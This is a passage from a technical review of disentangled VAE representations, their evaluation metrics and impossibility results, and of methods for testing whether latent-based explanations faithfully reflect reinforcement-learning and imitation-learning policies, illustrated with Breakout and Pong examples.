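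Over all rotations, the product of the lengths is smallest when the $c_j$ are perpendicular. Principal component analysis picks out the same directions. For a deep decoder, the argument applies locally, around each image, and assumes that every latent is either precise or collapsed. Rolínek and colleagues found that this assumption held for at least 90 per cent of training time on all five of their datasets.

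They also tested the explanation by training a beta-VAE whose encoder could output a full covariance matrix. On dSprites, its average disentanglement score was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for the standard beta-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. Even the standard model's code was far from fully disentangled.

Breakout's paddle and ball usually occupy different pixels, so their movements change the image in perpendicular directions, which helps a beta-VAE separate them. But when two latents affect the image equally, the preference for one pair of perpendicular directions over another disappears. Moving a round ball one pixel right changes the image about as much as moving it one pixel up, so this mechanism does little to favor encoding horizontal and vertical position over position along the two diagonals.

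Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, give pixel distances a larger role in explaining disentanglement. Training gives similar images neighbouring codes, so the reconstruction error determines which images become neighbours. On dSprites, the average distance between two images that differ in one factor is about 0.058 for horizontal position, 0.057 for vertical position, 0.025 for size, 0.022 for shape and 0.017 for rotation. Factors entered the code in the same order in the experiment with gradually increasing capacity.

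In many standard datasets, pixel distance grows steadily with the difference in a factor, so ordering images by pixel distance also orders them by factor. Michlo and colleagues built a dataset, XYSquares, without this property. Each image shows three coloured squares, each 8 pixels wide, which can take eight positions along each axis. These positions don't overlap, so moving a square to the next position produces the same pixel error as moving it across the image.

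Beta-VAEs did very badly on XYSquares, even with the best beta and code size found in a search. Moving the positions closer together, so that neighbouring squares overlapped, improved the scores. Adding a second reconstruction error, calculated on heavily blurred copies of the images, also improved the scores on the original images, because blurring makes nearby squares overlap.

Small, fast objects in games, like the eight-pixel ball in the earlier example, resemble these squares. Environments where objects jump between grid cells can have the property exactly. Michlo and colleagues conclude that separation in VAEs is largely accidental. Their blurred loss supports this conclusion, since it worked only because they knew which factors they wanted.

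### Measuring separation

Chen and colleagues introduced a widely used measure, the mutual information gap (MIG). For each known factor $v_k$, it takes the latent with the most information about that factor and subtracts the information in the second-best latent:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j(k)};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j(k)} I(z_j;v_k)\Big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of factors, $j(k)$ is the best latent for factor $k$, and $H(v_k)$ is the factor's entropy, the number of nats needed to specify it. Suppose the paddle has 16 equally likely positions, so its entropy is 2.77 nats. If one latent carries 2.5 nats about the paddle and the next best carries 0.3, the paddle's contribution is 0.79. If a rotation spreads the information equally over two latents, the contribution is zero.

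Eastwood and Williams proposed a set of scores known as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The researcher trains a model to predict each factor from the latents and records $R_{jk}$, the importance of latent $j$ for predicting factor $k$. The disentanglement of latent $j$ is

$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk}, \qquad P_{jk} = \frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_{k'} R_{jk'}} .$$

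A latent's disentanglement score equals 1 when the latent matters for only one factor and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average across latents, weighted by each latent's share of the total importance. A latent whose importance is split 90 to 10 between two factors scores only 0.53.

Completeness reverses the roles. For factor $k$ and a code of $M$ latents,

$$C_k = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \tilde P_{jk}\log_M \tilde P_{jk}, \qquad \tilde P_{jk} = \frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} R_{j'k}} ,$$

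and the overall score averages over factors. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

These scores can differ sharply for the same latents. Two latents that both encode only the paddle are perfectly disentangled, but the paddle's completeness is low and its MIG contribution is zero. If a single latent encodes both the paddle and the ball, and no other latent encodes either, completeness and MIG can both be perfect. That latent's disentanglement is zero, however, and a researcher who labelled it "paddle position" would be wrong. The disentanglement score is therefore the most relevant for naming latents.

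Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) compared six measures of disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Five tended to rise and fall together, especially MIG and DCI disentanglement, but the strength of the agreement varied by dataset. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also reports systematic differences between the measures.

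Both MIG and DCI require the true value of every factor for many images, and most reinforcement-learning environments don't provide these values. For Atari, Anand and colleagues had to use source code to get them. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) uses three simple grid environments, partly because their true factors were easy to obtain. A researcher who has only a robot's camera images can't compute either score.

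### The impossibility result

Locatello and colleagues also proved that no method can recover the factors of arbitrary data from images alone. Rotating a two-dimensional normal code illustrates the main idea of the proof.

Suppose a game generates images from two independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ for the paddle and $z_2$ for the ball, through a drawing function $g$. Define

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

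or $\hat z = Uz$ for short, where $U$ is a rotation matrix. The covariance of $\hat z$ is $UIU^\top = I$, so $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ are again independent standard normals. Now define a second drawing function, $\hat g(\hat z) = g(U^\top \hat z)$, which undoes the rotation before drawing.

Both models produce the same distribution of images, but in the second, moving either the paddle or the ball alone changes both latents. A learning method that receives only images can't distinguish the two models, and a code that matches either $z$ or $\hat z$ is entangled with respect to the other. Any angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees gives another such model, so there are infinitely many.

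The theorem covers every prior with a density and independent latents, not only the normal one. The construction extends to these priors if one converts each latent to a normal variable by matching quantiles, rotates, and converts back. The latents keep the same distribution, but each new latent depends on all the old ones almost everywhere.

A person would identify the paddle and the ball as the real factors by using knowledge about objects that the image distribution doesn't contain. The theorem doesn't rule out methods with useful built-in preferences, or inductive biases, such as a VAE's diagonal covariance, which gives some rotations of the latent code a higher loss. Locatello and colleagues show that such a preference must also match the data, because every method picks the wrong code for some generative models.

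### An experiment with 12,000 models

To test how well existing preferences match the usual datasets, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods, including beta-VAE, FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE, on seven image datasets. They used six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. All the models had the same network design and ten latents.

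The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. No method was consistently best, although the experimenters tested only six penalty strengths, fixed in advance, and a wider search might have favoured some methods.

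This would matter less if a researcher could train 50 models and recognise the good ones. Locatello and colleagues tried to identify good models without labels, using reconstruction error, the KL term, the lower bound and estimated total correlation. None of these correlated consistently with the disentanglement scores.

They also reused settings that had worked elsewhere and counted how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model. With the same dataset and measure but a new seed, it did so in 80.7 per cent of trials. The figure fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent when the measure changed as well. Chance alone would give about 50 per cent. The last two cases are closest to the situation of someone with a new game and no labels.

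The penalties apply to the sampled latents, which include noise, but most users of a code take the encoder's mean, as *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* does. As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the sampled latents generally fell, while that of the means generally rose, except with DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly. A policy trained on the means may therefore receive latents that depend on one another even when the sampled latents have low total correlation.

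The datasets were simple, synthetic and mostly free of clutter. They also had the advantage of independent factors, which frames from a trained policy lack.

### What skilled play does to the data

A good Breakout player keeps the paddle under the ball, so the frames rarely show one moving without the other. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove that if the true factors are correlated, as they are here, and the model's prior treats its latents as independent, the model can match the data distribution perfectly only with an entangled code. A disentangled code would generate every combination of the two factors, including some the data never contain, and this would lower the likelihood the model assigns to the data.

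This problem is worse than the one in the impossibility theorem, where the clean code and the mixed codes fit the data equally well. With correlated factors, the mixed codes score better on the objective than the clean one.

Träuble and colleagues then trained 4,260 models on image datasets in which they correlated one pair of factors. On Shapes3D, a dataset of coloured objects in a room, they tied object size to viewing angle. At the strongest correlation, their entanglement score for that pair was 0.38, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. At the weakest, the pair scored 0.13. The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets, with scores of 0.17 against 0.13 on dSprites and 0.20 against 0.16 on images of a robot arm.

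One mixed latent followed the main line of the correlation, along which both factors rise together, and the other encoded departures from that line. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, didn't reveal the mixing.

The linear paddle-and-ball example, with pixel variances of 40 and 2 and $s^2 = 1$, shows what this could mean for a game. With independent positions, the ball kept its latent until $\beta$ reached 2. If the positions instead have a correlation of 0.95, the principal components change from the separate paddle and ball positions to a joint movement with a variance of 41.8 and a remainder with a variance of 0.19. The remainder is mostly the ball's departure from the position that the paddle predicts. Its variance is below $\beta s^2$ even at $\beta = 1$, so its latent collapses. In this example, any correlation above about 0.70 makes the remainder's latent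 collapse at $\beta = 1$.

A traversal of the surviving latent would show the paddle and ball moving across the screen together. The code would no longer record the gap between them, which a player needs to decide which way to move. The gap varies less under more skilful policies, so frames from the best players give the least information about it.

Models trained on correlated data retain some useful structure. Träuble and colleagues found that one such model accurately reconstructed images with combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. The latent codes for these images extended the pattern of the training codes. A linear correction of the two mixed latents, using labels for only 100 images, reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17.

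*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no code can place correlated factors in independent groups of latents, even with full supervision. It proposes that training instead require conditional independence, meaning that the groups must be independent only given the value of a factor.

In reinforcement learning, researchers can also change the data by mixing in random play, or by interrupting the policy and moving the paddle. This breaks the correlation, but the new frames show situations that rarely occur under the policy, and random play alone may never reach the later stages of a game.

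### Extra information and stronger assumptions

One response to the impossibility theorem is to give the learning method more information than the images. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) do this for independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent sources from observations that mix them. They add an auxiliary variable $u$, such as the time or the recent history, and assume that the sources are independent once $u$ is known. They then train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of observation and $u$ from pairs with a randomly chosen $u$. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) introduces the identifiable VAE, which applies the same idea by replacing a VAE's fixed prior with one that depends on $u$.

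An example shows why this can rule out the rotation. Suppose both latents have a variance of 1 in one level of a game, while in another level the first has a variance of 4 and the second still has a variance of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the latents are uncorrelated in the first level but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second, so only the unrotated code is independent in both levels.

The auxiliary variable has to change the factors in sufficiently different ways. According to *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022), which summarises these results, the factors can then be recovered up to a linear transformation. This transformation may still mix the factors, so further conditions are needed to get a separate latent for each one.

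An agent's actions provide extra information. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues compare what happens after an action with what happens after doing nothing. If an action affects only one factor, the ratio of the next observation's probabilities in the two cases depends on that factor alone, because the terms for the other factors cancel. Their theorem guarantees recovery of the factors if every factor responds to some action and the learned solution is sparse, so that an action's effect appears in only one latent. On the three grid environments, their method recovered the controllable factors from pixels and beat the other methods they tested.

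The guarantee covers only what the agent can control. In Breakout, actions move the paddle immediately but affect the ball only when it hits the paddle. Comparing actions should therefore isolate the paddle, but there is no guarantee that it will isolate the ball, even though a policy depends on both.

Weak supervision uses pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, without labels for which ones. Ada-GVAE estimates which latents stay the same within a pair and averages their values across the two images. If only the paddle has moved, a code that mixes paddle and ball must change two latents, while a disentangled code changes one. When Träuble and colleagues gave this method pairs that differed in one factor, it often reached perfect disentanglement scores despite strong correlations between factors. Consecutive video frames could supply such pairs, but in a game several objects may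 move between frames. Ada-GVAE also failed on XYSquares, so training on pairs doesn't remove the dependence on pixel distance.

Other researchers restrict the code instead. Latent quantisation allows each latent only a limited set of values, so the possible codes form a grid, and rotating the grid generally moves points off it. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) adds a total-correlation penalty to discrete latents. *Tripod* (2024) combines quantisation with a preference for independent latents and a limit on how far one latent can alter the effect of another.

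Across four image benchmarks, Tripod outperformed versions with only one or two of its three biases. It scored 0.64 for disentanglement, 0.57 for completeness and 0.93 for informativeness, so its codes contained nearly all the information about the factors but still spread some factors over several latents. As with earlier methods, researchers could establish this only because they knew the factors.

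Recent theory replaces statistical independence with assumptions about how each factor changes the image. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives such conditions for recovering the factors without assumptions about their distribution. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) assume that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions at every point, along with some technical conditions. They prove that independent factors can then be recovered, up to reordering and rescaling, if at most one has a normal distribution. Correlated factors can also be recovered if every combination of their values is possible.

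Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but the two results are compatible because Locatello and colleagues considered arbitrary generative models. The condition that at most one factor is normal also excludes the rotated normal code used above.

Breakout partly fits the new assumptions. The paddle and ball usually change different pixels, so their effects are perpendicular. If the latents were the ball's position and the gap between ball and paddle, changing either would move the paddle, so their effects would overlap. The assumption of perpendicular effects therefore favours one latent per object. But skilled play leaves out many combinations of paddle and ball position that the game allows, so frames from it provide little evidence about how to encode those combinations.

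### Whether people find the codes easier to understand

Disentanglement scores compare latents with a list of factors, and a good score doesn't guarantee that a person can use the latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with human participants, who adjusted the latents of a generated image until it matched a target image closely enough. Ross and colleagues expected people to finish more quickly and reliably when they understood what each latent did.

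They first used dSprites and an artificial set of curves, each with five known factors, and compared the true generating process with autoencoders and VAEs. They also set a simpler task in which participants guessed the value of one latent from examples of its effect, much as a reader interprets a latent traversal. The reconstruction task distinguished entangled from disentangled models much more reliably than the guessing task did. This is a reason for caution about papers whose only evidence is traversals.

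On MNIST, which has no list of true factors, methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also produced codes that people found easier to use. Large online experiments and small think-aloud studies both showed this. The result supports using disentanglement scores as a rough guide for choosing between methods, but it doesn't show that an individual model's score predicts how well people will understand it.

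Interactive reconstruction needs a decoder and participants but no factor labels, so researchers could apply it to game frames. They would have to choose carefully how to measure whether a reconstruction matches its target, because with ordinary pixel error a participant could pass with the ball missing from the picture.

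## What makes a feature faithful to a policy

A latent code that perfectly separates the ball from the paddle may still reveal little about how a policy uses them. An explanation built on latents must meet three requirements: the code must predict the policy's actions, the actions must change in the expected way when a latent changes, and each latent must track the property people think it tracks. Each requirement needs its own measurement, because an explanation can meet one and fail another.

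### Fidelity, reliance and correct labels

Fidelity is how well a simple model can reproduce the policy's output from the code. To measure it, a researcher records states while the policy plays, fits a small tree or linear rule $g$ to predict the action from the code $z$, and calculates how often the two agree in new states:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr\big[g(z(s)) = \pi(s)\big].$$

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) scores extracted rules this way, using recall and F1 as well as accuracy. Recall and F1 matter when one action dominates. If a policy stays still in 90 per cent of frames, a rule that always predicts "stay" is 90 per cent accurate but explains nothing. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) points out that high fidelity can coexist with bad play, since a few wrong moves may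 lose a game.

Reliance means that changing a latent changes the policy's action as the explanation predicts. The researcher sets latent $j$ to a new value, leaves the others alone, and compares the policy's new action with $g$'s prediction for the edited code. Edits that should change the action need a separate score from edits that shouldn't, because most small edits don't change the action and an explanation could otherwise score well by predicting no change.

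A latent's label is correct if the property people see in a traversal of that latent is the one the encoder responds to in the states the policy visits. A traversal alone can't establish this because it tests only the decoder. To check a latent labeled "ball", a researcher with access to the game's simulator can take frames from play, move only the ball, encode the frames again and see which latents change. If the label is correct, moving everything except the ball should leave that latent unchanged.

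An explanation can have fidelity without using the features the policy relies on, as with the mimic tree that branches on the paddle's position while the policy responds to the ball's. It can also correctly identify a feature the policy relies on but lack fidelity because it covers too little of the policy's behavior. For example, a policy may move right more often when the ball's latent rises, as the explanation predicts, while most of its actions depend on enemies that the explanation leaves out.

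A latent can predict and control the policy's action even when its label is wrong. Suppose a researcher traverses a latent only on early Breakout frames, where the wall of bricks is intact, and only the ball moves. If the latent also responds to gaps in the wall later in the game, "ball position" is the wrong label. A latent can also have a correct label but neither predict nor control the action, such as one that accurately tracks a clock the policy ignores.

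*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes a related distinction between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness, for robot policies that write out their reasoning. Observed outputs are enough to assess behavioural faithfulness, but assessing mechanistic faithfulness requires intervening on the intermediate steps. Fidelity is therefore evidence of behavioural faithfulness, while reliance is evidence of mechanistic faithfulness.

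### A decision that depends on a difference

Let $b$ and $p$ be the horizontal positions of the ball and the paddle, and suppose they are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The policy moves right exactly when $b - p > 0$. The code $(b, p)$ is perfectly disentangled.

The best single-split tree on this code uses a rule such as "move right when $b > 0$". On a plot of $b$ against $p$, the states spread evenly in all directions around the origin. The tree's boundary, $b = 0$, crosses the policy's boundary, $b = p$, at 45 degrees. The tree and the policy therefore disagree in two opposite 45-degree wedges, or a quarter of the circle, so fidelity is 75 per cent.

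Now rotate the code:

$$z_1 = \frac{b-p}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{b+p}{\sqrt 2}.$$

A single split at $z_1 = 0$ agrees with the policy in every state. This code is worse by every measure of disentanglement because each latent mixes the two objects equally. However, the Gaussian rotation theorem implies that images alone give no reason to prefer either code. $z_1$ is still easy to name because it measures how far the ball is to the right of the paddle.

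More splits improve the tree on the disentangled code, but slowly. Suppose the tree divides the ball's range into $m$ equally likely bands and splits each band once on the paddle's position. It then has $2m - 1$ splits, its boundary is a staircase along the diagonal, and its fidelity is $1 - 1/(4m)$. Three splits therefore give 87.5 per cent fidelity, but reaching 99 per cent takes 49 splits, which makes the tree hard to read even when every split has a clear name.

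Skilled play makes the single split on the ball less accurate. If the two positions have a correlation $\rho$, the rule "move right when $b > 0$" has a fidelity of

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

At $\rho = 0.95$ this is 55 per cent, barely better than chance. When the paddle follows the ball closely, it is hard to tell from the ball's position alone which side of the paddle the ball is on.

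A linear rule would avoid the problem, because it could match the policy exactly on the disentangled code by giving $b$ a weight of 1 and $p$ a weight of −1. The quality of an explanation therefore depends on the type of simple model as well as on the code. The variables a policy uses to decide can differ from the factors of the scene, and a linear rule would fail if the policy used a product or a ratio of those factors.

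### Changing a latent and watching the action

When a policy takes the code as its input, an experimenter can test whether it relies on a latent by clamping that latent. They encode a frame, record the policy's action, replace the latent with a chosen value, and feed the edited code to the policy. Repeating this over many frames and values shows where the action changes. In the example above, clamping $b$ would show that the action switches at $b = p$, which differs from frame to frame, so the rule "right when $b > 0$" is wrong.

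However, clamping can create codes the policy has never encountered. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping single coordinates between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.

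The edits that best distinguish two correlated features are also the least like ordinary play. In skilled Breakout play, the paddle stays close to the ball. With a correlation of 0.95 between their latents, each scaled to unit variance, the gap between them has a standard deviation of only 0.32. Moving the paddle's latent by 2 from a typical frame therefore produces a gap of more than six standard deviations. Smaller edits would stay closer to ordinary play, but they may not separate the effect of the ball from that of the paddle.

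Leaving the natural range isn't always a problem. Grant and colleagues call a change harmless if the later layers cancel it out, and pernicious if it activates a normally dormant pathway. Suppose a policy tracks only the paddle in ordinary play but has a unit that moves the paddle right whenever the ball is very far to its right. Clamping the ball's latent to an extreme value would trigger this unit and seem to confirm that the policy follows the ball. That explanation would be false, because the unit never fires in ordinary play.

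They propose an additional training loss that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In a test on a language model, this loss reduced the divergence without lowering task accuracy, though they present it only as a first step. Another safeguard is a matched control. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes edits at two neighbouring positions in a language model that disturbed the activations by similar amounts. One edit recovered 24.3 per cent of the model's stated confidence and the other −1.4 per cent, so general disruption couldn't explain the effect. A comparable control for a game policy would change a supposedly irrelevant latent by an amount as unusual as the change to the latent being tested.

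Clamping isn't possible when the policy takes pixels as input. The experimenter can instead edit a latent, decode the result into an image, and feed that image to the policy. The experimenter should compare the policy's action on this image with its action on an image decoded from the unedited code, because reconstruction alone may change what the policy does. If the decoder leaves out the ball, the policy receives an image without a ball both before and after the edit.

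*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) applies a version of this idea to an agent's activations. The method encodes the activations, uses gradient descent to find a nearby code that would make the agent choose a different action, and decodes that code into a game image. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) showed images made this way to five Atari agents, each with five or six possible actions. Only 17 to 28 per cent of the images made the agents choose the intended action.

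Huber and colleagues suggest that one likely reason is that the training objective applied the intended action only to the latent codes, and nothing ensured that the final pixels would produce it. Their own method trains an image generator to turn frames where the agent takes one action into frames where it takes another. It succeeded in 46 to 70 per cent of cases. Some of the remaining failures may come from how the generated frames were fed back to the agents. The agents expect four consecutive frames, but the researchers gave them four copies of a single generated frame, so nothing in the game appeared to move. Participants in a user study also complained of visual artefacts in the images, and a policy could react to those too.

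Decoded images were more informative about an agent with a known defect, a Space Invaders player that couldn't see its own laser cannon. In one example from the same study, the generator moved the cannon for a normal agent but not for the defective one.

Researchers who control the game can move the ball itself, so they don't need a decoder. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches the game's true variables for the smallest changes that alter the policy's action. The search is exact and doesn't require a model that imitates the policy, but it only works in games with discrete states and known variables. Similar tests can also check other explanations, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used counterfactual reasoning to evaluate claims based on saliency maps of Atari agents. It concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining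 behaviour.

### Finding a variable in a network

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a variable, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the last layer of a Pong policy has two activations, one equal to $b - p$ and the other to the score, and the output gives the score zero weight. A probe could recover the score perfectly, but changing that activation would not alter the action. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the variable, and that a powerful enough probe can score well by fitting noise.

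*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe can find in a robot policy with what the policy uses. The policy, π0.5, takes camera images, joint positions and a written instruction. A linear probe on an early layer predicted how much of the task remained with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Larger probes did much worse on shuffled labels, so the result wasn't just from fitting noise.

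The experimenters then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple. The robot's movements did not count as progress on the new task, but the probe's prediction hardly changed. The probe probably relied on the images and not on the instruction.

To test whether the policy used the signal, they edited the activations $h$ along the probe's weights $w$:

$$\tilde h = h + \frac{\Delta}{\|w\|^2}\, w .$$

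This edit changes the probe's prediction by exactly $\Delta$. If the policy relied on the signal, it should then have acted as though it were at a different point in the task. But the predictions of probes on later layers didn't change, and the actions didn't match the later part of the demonstration. The test covered only five demonstrations. It also doesn't prove that the policy ignores progress, because the network may use progress in a form that this direction doesn't capture.

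Probes can also miss variables that matter. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both errors in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from parts of the network that no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, swapping activations changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. The Pong agent described earlier, which had a perfect score but very low probe scores, may be another case of the second error. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports the first error in a language model, where many features with large probe weights have little influence on behaviour.

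A separately trained VAE gives even weaker evidence of use than a probe, because it doesn't read the policy's activations at all.

### Choosing which latents an imitator may use

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* describes an experiment that directly tests which latents a policy should use. It concerns behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recorded states. The network can learn to rely on a variable that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them, such as a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. This mistake barely affects its accuracy on the expert's recordings, but can make it perform very badly when it chooses the actions itself.

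The experimenters created this problem in five tasks: MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill; Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version of each task, the imitator also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in the state or as a digit drawn on the screen. Experts often repeat actions, so the previous action predicts the next one well.

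The additional information made the imitators play worse. In Pong, the confounded imitator predicted held-out expert actions better than the ordinary one but earned less reward when it played. Statistics on the recordings also failed to distinguish the misleading input from the real causes. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, which is between the 0.38 and 0.71 bits shared by the two real causes.

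The proposed solution trains a single network to act with any subset of its inputs. A mask $G$ contains a 1 for each variable the policy may use and a 0 for each it may not, and the policy is

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big),$$

where $X$ is the list of variables and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Training draws a new mask at random each time, so the network learns what to do with every subset. For the Atari games, $X$ consisted of the latent means from a beta-VAE, 30 for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. With 30 latents there are about a billion possible masks.

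To find a good mask, the program plays an episode with one, records the total reward, and fits a linear model that gives each latent a single weight. It then favours masks with high predicted rewards and repeats the process. With the linear model, the program only has to estimate 30 weights instead of searching a billion masks, but the model assumes that each latent contributes independently of the others. Another version finds the states where the masked policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there.

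In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of episodes of trying different masks in the environment brought the reward close to that of an imitator without the misleading variable, and the search selected the correct variables. GAIL, which trains an imitator to behave indistinguishably from the expert, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. DAgger, which repeatedly has the expert label states the imitator reaches, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

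The search matched an imitator that used a beta-VAE on frames without the digit in Pong and UpNDown, and it clearly outperformed the confounded imitator in Enduro. Training with random masks and then allowing every latent helped only in UpNDown. Asking the expert didn't work in the Atari games. The fixed VAE code lowered performance somewhat, even without the digit.

The experimenters checked the selected latents in Pong by replacing the rejected ones with random values and decoding the result. The digit changed, but the ball and paddles stayed in place. When they rejected the same number of latents at random, the ball and paddles changed too. This is evidence that the selected latents are labeled correctly, although the check consists of a few decoded images. It is also evidence that the imitator relies on them, since it can't use a latent that the mask removes. The search rewards good play,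 so it doesn't establish which features the expert used.

Masks work only if some latents carry the useful variables and others carry the misleading one. If every latent mixes the two, removing the previous action also removes something the policy needs. The experimenters tested this by applying a random rotation to MountainCar's three variables. After 30 episodes of search, the reward was −145 with the rotated variables and −137 with the originals. With 20 expert queries, it was −165 and −140, respectively. These results support the argument, but the test used known variables rather than beta-VAE latents. The paper doesn't measure how well the Atari codes separated their factors. A digit in its own corner of the screen should also be fairly easy to separate from the ball.

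*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticises both the use of simplified tasks with an artificial misleading variable and the need for access to the environment. But *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports similar confusion without an added variable, in an imitator that was trained on ordinary Pong frames and relied on the displayed score. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) address the problem of access by varying only the system's starting state, without rewards or expert queries. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a variable that influences the expert, but it still requires a disentangled representation.

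*Object-Aware Regularization* also tests a reimplementation of the masking method on 27 confounded Atari games. A policy trained on a fixed beta-VAE code predicted the expert's actions no better than chance until the researchers added action prediction to the VAE's training. This fits the earlier evidence that training for reconstruction can discard information needed to play. Even with that change, the method without its mask search scored an average of 71.7 per cent of the way from random to human play, compared with 73.2 per cent for ordinary cloning. On six games, 100 episodes of mask search improved the results only slightly. The reimplementation isn't an exact replication, because it used single frames instead of pairs and different demonstrations, but its results cast doubt on how well the original Atari results generalise.

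In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the method doesn't need disentangled features. They applied masks to the features of an ordinary convolutional network in a simulated task where one robot arm passes a cube to another. The training scenes contained six irrelevant cubes that were absent from the test scenes. The success rate in the test scenes was 0.82 with the selected mask and 0.23 for the standard imitator. A random mask reached 0.48, so part of the gain probably came from training with masks rather than from finding the right one.

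Their proof shows that dependence between features doesn't prevent a learner from identifying how the relevant ones determine the action. It doesn't address a single feature that mixes a cause with a misleading variable, which is the problem the MountainCar rotation creates. The resulting mask also covers 153,600 unnamed features, so it can improve a robot's performance without showing a person which objects in the scene the robot responds to.

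## Training the policy and the code together

A code learned from images alone can leave out details that a policy needs, as the masking experiments on Atari suggested. Yang and colleagues try to avoid this by training one encoder on rewards and image prediction at the same time. Their method, the action-conditional beta-VAE, appeared as a preprint in 2018 and at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. They argue that it makes the policy transparent because the policy's inputs are latents that a decoder can turn into pictures. The preprint's evidence is mostly traversals, which are a poor test of this method in particular. With joint training, a high beta can also stop the policy from learning well.

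### One encoder, two uses

The encoder receives a frame $s_t$ and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of $n$ latents. The policy network receives all $2n$ numbers and outputs an action vector $a_t$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is smaller than $n$. The environment carries out the action and returns the next frame, $s_{t+1}$.

Meanwhile, the program samples a code $z_t$ from the means and standard deviations, as in any VAE. It then adds the action vector to the first $m$ latents and leaves the others alone:

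$$\tilde z_t = z_t + (a_{t,1},\dots,a_{t,m},0,\dots,0).$$

From $\tilde z_t$ the decoder predicts the next frame. Training maximises

$$L_{AC} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(s_{t+1}\,|\,\tilde z_t)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z_t|s_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

together with the policy's own objective, which for the Atari games is

$$L_{policy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_t|s_t)\,A(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

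The advantage $A$ is the difference between the return that followed the action and the return that a second network, the critic, had predicted. Actions that turn out better than predicted become more probable. The total is

$$L_{total} = L_{policy} + \alpha L_{AC}.$$

For the Atari games, Yang and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.001 and $\beta$ to 10, so the KL penalty has a weight of only 0.01 in the total.

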